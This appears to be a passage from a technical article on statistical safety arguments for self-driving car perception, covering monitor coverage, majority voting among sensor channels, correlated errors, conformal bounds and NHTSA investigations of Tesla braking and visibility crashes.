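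| 30 km/h | 15 m | 23 m |
| 50 km/h | 35 m | 46 m |
| 100 km/h | 118 m | 140 m |

With these values, the 36-metre zone in which Buerkle and colleagues tested their monitor is long enough for about 50 kilometres an hour if no frames are missed, but far too short for a motorway. A coverage figure from one zone therefore supports a safety argument only up to the speed for which that zone is long enough.

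The car can check several of these limits while driving. It measures its own speed, and a map of observed free space shows where its view ends. But it cannot check whether every visible object inside the zone is on the list.

### The part that no alarm reaches

Some violations of "no misses" do set off an alarm, and the car can respond by slowing down. For the others, the developer has to establish a rate before the car goes into service:

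residual miss rate = P(miss) × (1 − coverage)

Suppose a car meets 20 relevant objects an hour, and the detector misses one in 1,000 of them for long enough to matter. That is one miss in 50 hours of driving. The monitor's coverage then determines how often a miss passes without an alarm:

| Coverage | Average time between misses without an alarm |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 50 hours |
| 78% | 227 hours |
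| 90% | 500 hours |
| 99% | 5,000 hours |
| 99.9% | 50,000 hours |

Weast puts the rate of injury crashes for human drivers at about one in 50,000 hours. This is not directly comparable with the rate of misses without an alarm, because most of those misses would not end in a crash, since the woman may walk on or the car may turn away. But with a monitor that has 78 percent coverage, safety depends heavily on luck or a very good detector.

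Coverage is also hard to establish, because only misses provide evidence about it. To show with 95 percent confidence that coverage is at least 99 percent, a developer needs about 300 independent misses, and the monitor must catch all of them. At one miss in 50 hours, that takes 15,000 hours of labelled driving. A better detector makes the monitor harder to test because it produces fewer misses. Misses created by deleting reports can't replace real ones, because they are usually too easy to catch.

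The formula also requires the fraction of the detector's misses that the monitor catches, not the monitor's success rate on all objects. A monitor that finds 99.9 percent of all objects may still find few of those that the detector misses, if the same objects are hard for both.

### Three subsystems and a majority vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one crash caused by the car per billion hours of driving. They put the fatality rate for human drivers at one per million hours, and argue that society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing directly that a car meets the target would take more than a billion hours of recorded driving. They estimate that a car is driven 300 hours a year, so 3.3 million cars would need a year to record a billion hours.

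Their way out is to build three subsystems independently of each other, each with a different technology. Each one decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. If p is the highest rate at which any of them makes a safety-critical miss, the derivation runs:

1. The majority misses a danger if exactly two subsystems miss it, or if all three do.
2. Add up the probabilities that each of the three possible pairs misses it. This sum counts the case where all three miss it three times, so it is at least as large as the probability that the majority is wrong.
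3. Assume that any pair misses the same danger with a probability of at most c · p², where c is a constant. If the subsystems' misses are independent, c is 1.
4. The majority then misses a danger with a probability of at most 3cp².
5. The same reasoning gives 3cp² for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp².

With c = 1, a target of one error in a billion hours allows each subsystem one error of each kind in about 77,000 hours. This is the basis for the claim that a data set on the order of 100,000 hours is enough, instead of a billion. But a system that averages one failure in 77,000 hours has a 37 percent chance of running that long without any, so a test with 95 percent confidence would take about three times as long. That is still several thousand times less than a billion hours.

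The condition in step 3 allows subsystems to fail together less often than chance predicts and limits only how much more often they may do so. A moderately larger c does little harm, but at c = 100 each subsystem can make only one error of each kind in about 775,000 hours, which requires ten times as much testing as c = 1.

The smaller data set cannot show what c is. If no two subsystems miss the same danger in 77,000 hours, the true rate of shared misses could still be as high as one in 26,000 hours, at 95 percent confidence. The data cannot rule out the worst case, in which every miss by one subsystem is also a miss by another. Then c is 1/p, or 77,000, and the vote brings no benefit. Evidence for a small c therefore has to come from knowledge of how the sensors fail.

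Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite weaknesses. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts from particles in the air. Since the derivation treats misses and ghosts separately, these errors do not count as a shared miss.

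The argument about fog is only partly convincing, because lidar also loses beams in fog and then misses real objects. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply, in effect, that a lidar in heavy fog would classify high speeds as dangerous, so the car would slow down. This holds if the lidar subsystem treats unobserved space as possibly dangerous. If it votes "safe" whenever it detects nothing, its vote is the same when fog blocks its view as when it has a clear view of an empty road.

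Existing detectors provide some evidence about c. In the nuScenes results of Cao and colleagues, the camera and lidar detectors missed the same pedestrian 1.3 times as often as independence would predict. For all objects within 10 metres, the factor was 1.8. The detectors missed so many pedestrians that the pedestrian factor could not have been higher than 1.7, so 1.3 is not as small as it looks.

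As two detectors improve, the ratio of their actual shared misses to the number predicted by assuming independence can rise. Suppose one object in 1,000 is invisible to both, and all other misses are independent. If each detector misses 1 percent of objects, shared misses are 11 times as frequent as independence predicts. If each misses only 0.2 percent, shared misses are 250 times as frequent as predicted, because the invisible objects now make up half of each detector's misses and nearly all of the shared ones.

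### What fusion does to each kind of error

Weast proposes two independent channels instead of three, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. If each has a safety-relevant failure once in 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. He considers it realistic to prove the 10,000-hour figure, since a fleet of 100 cars could do it in a few months.

This works for misses if the car brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, but it then also brakes for every phantom that either channel reports. If it brakes only when both do, it avoids most phantoms but misses every danger that either channel misses. The table shows the effect for channels that each miss 1 percent of dangers and report a phantom in 1 percent of safe situations. Its lower rows assume an error correlation of 0.60, which Gottschalk and colleagues found between image classifiers.

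| Brake if | Correlation | Dangers missed | Phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel reports danger | | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two channels does | 0 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two channels do | 0 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three channels do | 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Either of two channels does | 0.60 | 0.60% | 1.40% |
| Both of two channels do | 0.60 | 1.40% | 0.60% |

With two channels, a designer can reduce one type of error, missed or phantom objects, only by increasing the other. A majority vote among three channels reduces both. When the channels' errors are correlated, every rule reduces errors by less, and the two-channel rules also increase the other error by less.

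Weast accepts the extra phantoms. He regards unnecessary braking as uncomfortable but not a cause of crashes, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are more worried about it, because hard braking at high speed can be dangerous if a car is close behind.

A monitor that checks a detector is also a form of fusion. If it can only add missing objects, the result resembles the "either" rule. If it can also delete reports it classifies as phantoms, a report needs the support of both, and the whole system misses any object the monitor misses.

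### Testing independence on the Lyft recordings

The published results for *Safe Perception* allow a rough test of independence. At a threshold of 0.1, the PointPillars detector missed 18 of the 3,046 labelled objects, and the monitor alone missed 4.

If the misses were independent, the expected number of objects missed by both would be 18 × 4 / 3,046, or about 0.02. The combined system missed 4. The same comparison for the other thresholds gives:

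| Detector threshold | Missed by detector | Missed by monitor alone | Expected shared misses if independent | Missed by combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 4 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 4 | 0.03 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 4 | 0.12 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 4 | 0.71 | 4 |

One explanation is that PointPillars and the monitor missed the same four vehicles. If the monitor's misses fell on objects at random, the chance that all four would be among the detector's 18 misses is about one in a billion, so something about the vehicles would have to be the cause. All four were largely hidden behind a closer vehicle, and Buerkle and colleagues note that most of the detector's misses at thresholds up to 0.3 were hidden objects. If the two did miss the same four vehicles, the factor c is 169, the highest value possible with these miss counts.

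The other explanation is that the detector found some or all of the four vehicles and the monitor deleted them. The monitor deletes reports without enough lidar support. At a threshold of 0.1, combining the detector and monitor reduced the number of phantoms from 224 to 179, which could not happen if the monitor only added objects. According to the paper's text, the monitor also flagged every object that PointPillars missed. If that is literally true, the four remaining misses can only come from deletion.

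The paper does not settle the question, because it does not say which objects each component missed. The explanations lead to different remedies:

- **If the misses are shared,** coverage at a threshold of 0.1 is 14 of 18, or 78 percent, and a different kind of sensor would be needed to raise it.
- **If the monitor deleted correct reports,** coverage could be as high as 100 percent. The designer could then prevent the remaining misses by no longer letting the monitor delete anything, at the price of more phantoms.

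A table would answer the question if it had four entries for each threshold: objects found by both the detector and the monitor, by the detector only, by the monitor only, and by neither. Cao and colleagues published such a table for their two detectors.

Eighteen misses are too few to support a strong claim about coverage. If the monitor caught 14 of them, its true coverage could be as low as 56 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it caught all 18, it could be as low as 85 percent. Even these limits assume that the misses are independent, but one hidden vehicle may account for several of them in successive frames.

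According to Buerkle and colleagues, none of the four missed vehicles could have affected the car directly, because the monitor had found the closer vehicle each time. The monitor therefore met the limited version of "no misses" in this test. If the objects were independent, zero relevant misses in about 3,000 would put the true rate below 0.1 percent per object, which is good for a single component but far from one in a billion hours.

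### What statistical guarantees cover

Three methods turn test results into a numerical statement about the whole vehicle or its misses. They give different guarantees, and each depends on an assumption about the data.

A confusion matrix lists how often a detector gives each answer for each true class, including "nothing there". Engineers can put these rates into a step-by-step model of a car approaching a crossing and calculate the probability that it stops when someone is crossing and drives on when no one is. The result is exact for the model, but the model assumes that the rates match conditions on the road and, in the simplest version, that errors are independent from frame to frame.

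Misses that persist from frame to frame violate the second assumption, and an average rate in the matrix can hide them. If one pedestrian in ten wears dark clothes, and the detector misses 73 percent of those pedestrians and 3 percent of the others, the matrix gives a miss rate of 10 percent. A car with three chances to detect each pedestrian then misses one pedestrian in 26 all three times, not the one in 1,000 that the model predicts. A separate matrix for dark clothes would correct this, but only if the developer thinks to make one.

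A perception contract states which perception outputs are good enough to keep the car safe in each actual situation. If a pedestrian is standing 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, the contract requires a report within ε of her position. If she is 60 metres ahead, an empty list may be acceptable. Engineers can then prove, without statistics, that the planner and the brakes keep the car safe whenever perception satisfies the contract.

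The safety argument must still show how often perception satisfies the contract. About 4,600 independent test situations without a violation would support the claim, with 99 percent confidence, that perception satisfies it in at least 99.9 percent of situations, provided the tests are a random sample of the situations the car will meet. The car can't check the whole contract while driving, because it would have to know the true situation. Of the three methods, this one defines "relevant" most clearly, since an object is relevant exactly when the contract requires it to be on the list.

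The **conformal bounds** method chooses the detector's threshold from labelled examples, much as Sandireddy did for the fire detectors, so that the miss rate stays below a chosen limit α. With n examples that each contain a relevant object, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. An object gets a score of 0 if the detector produced no box for it.

A new object then scores below the threshold with probability at most α. With 999 examples and an α of 1 percent, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. An α of 0.01 percent requires at least 9,999 examples.

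The guarantee holds however the detector works, but only if the new object and the examples come from the same distribution. Driving in fog after calibrating in sunshine breaks this condition, and so does counting many frames from a single drive as separate examples. The examples also include only objects that annotators labelled.

Even when the condition holds, the bound applies only to the average. If 5 percent of the objects appear at night, the detector could miss 15 percent of those and 0.25 percent of the rest, and keep the overall rate within 1 percent. If the detector produces no box at all for more than 1 percent of objects, the threshold falls to 0 and every image triggers an alarm. Sandireddy's fire detectors came close to this with the fires that scored 0.00.

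A conformal threshold therefore limits P(miss) for the detector, under conditions like those in the examples. It does not bound the share of the remaining misses that a monitor catches. A developer who wants to bound that share needs a separate set of examples made up only of misses.

### Two investigations of Tesla

Designers can reduce misses by accepting more phantoms. Whether they should depends on how much harm each does on real roads, and two US investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance systems offer some evidence. Both cover Full Self-Driving (FSD), and the one about phantoms also covers the simpler Autopilot and Tesla's adaptive cruise control. The driver has to supervise all of these systems.

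The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into "phantom braking" in February 2022. Drivers had complained that their cars slowed suddenly with nothing in the lane ahead, often on fast, sunlit roads with shadows on the surface. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a typical car slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, and the driver overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

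The other investigation began in October 2024 and concerns crashes in sun glare, dust and similar conditions. FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added software meant to detect when they can't see well and warn the driver. This software monitors conditions, not individual objects. In the crashes covered by NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it did not detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before the impact.

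| | Phantom braking | Reduced visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered at first | 695,000 | 2.4 million |
| Incidents | About 25,900 | 9 |
| Collisions | None found | 9 |
| Deaths | None | 1 |
| Outcome | Closed, June 2026 | Upgraded, March 2026 |

NHTSA closed the phantom-braking case because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", and noted that complaints had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. It added that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the person who died in the other case was a pedestrian.

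Tesla's own analysis found that an improved version of the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. According to NHTSA, in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These were missed objects, and the monitor meant to flag the conditions that led to them either failed or left the driver too little time to react.

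Phantoms and misses came to light in different ways, so the numbers are weak evidence that phantoms are frequent and harmless while misses are rare and deadly. A driver whose car brakes for nothing notices at once and can complain, but one whose car has overlooked a vehicle may simply brake, without knowing whether the system would have done so. Misses therefore surface mainly through crashes, and all nine visibility incidents were crashes because of how NHTSA collected them. The figures do not show how many misses caused no harm. The crash count may also be too low, since NHTSA believes limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

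The phantom figures are limited too. They describe moderate braking with an attentive driver who could override it, and a driverless car has no such driver. They cover only Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022.

Two deaths in October 2025 fall outside that range, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each case, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane and another vehicle hit it from behind. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) matches the Arizona crash to a report that Tesla filed with the regulator. The report gives the car's speed as 0 and the status of the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged".

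Nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell why the cars stopped. Tesla had the crash narrative and software version redacted as confidential in both reports, according to Popa's (2026) *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* gives phantom braking as one possible cause, and another as the system stopping the cars after the drivers fell asleep or had a medical emergency.

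The complaints do little to settle which explanation is right. The cars in them did not come to a complete stop, which is evidence against phantom braking as the cause of these stops. But the drivers in the complaints usually pressed the accelerator, which a sleeping driver would not have done. If a phantom did cause either stop, phantoms have led to at least one death that the closed investigation did not count.

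The visibility investigation has since grown to about 3.2 million vehicles. On 2 July 2026, the regulator asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. In another crash, on 13 October, a Tesla drove through cones and flares at a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed this when Digital Trends published *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes, based on redacted federal records, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

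The evidence gives some support for moderate braking when only one channel reports a danger, at least with an attentive driver on board. It does not support stopping in a motorway lane in response to a single channel, because a stationary car is itself an obstacle that the next vehicle may fail to detect.
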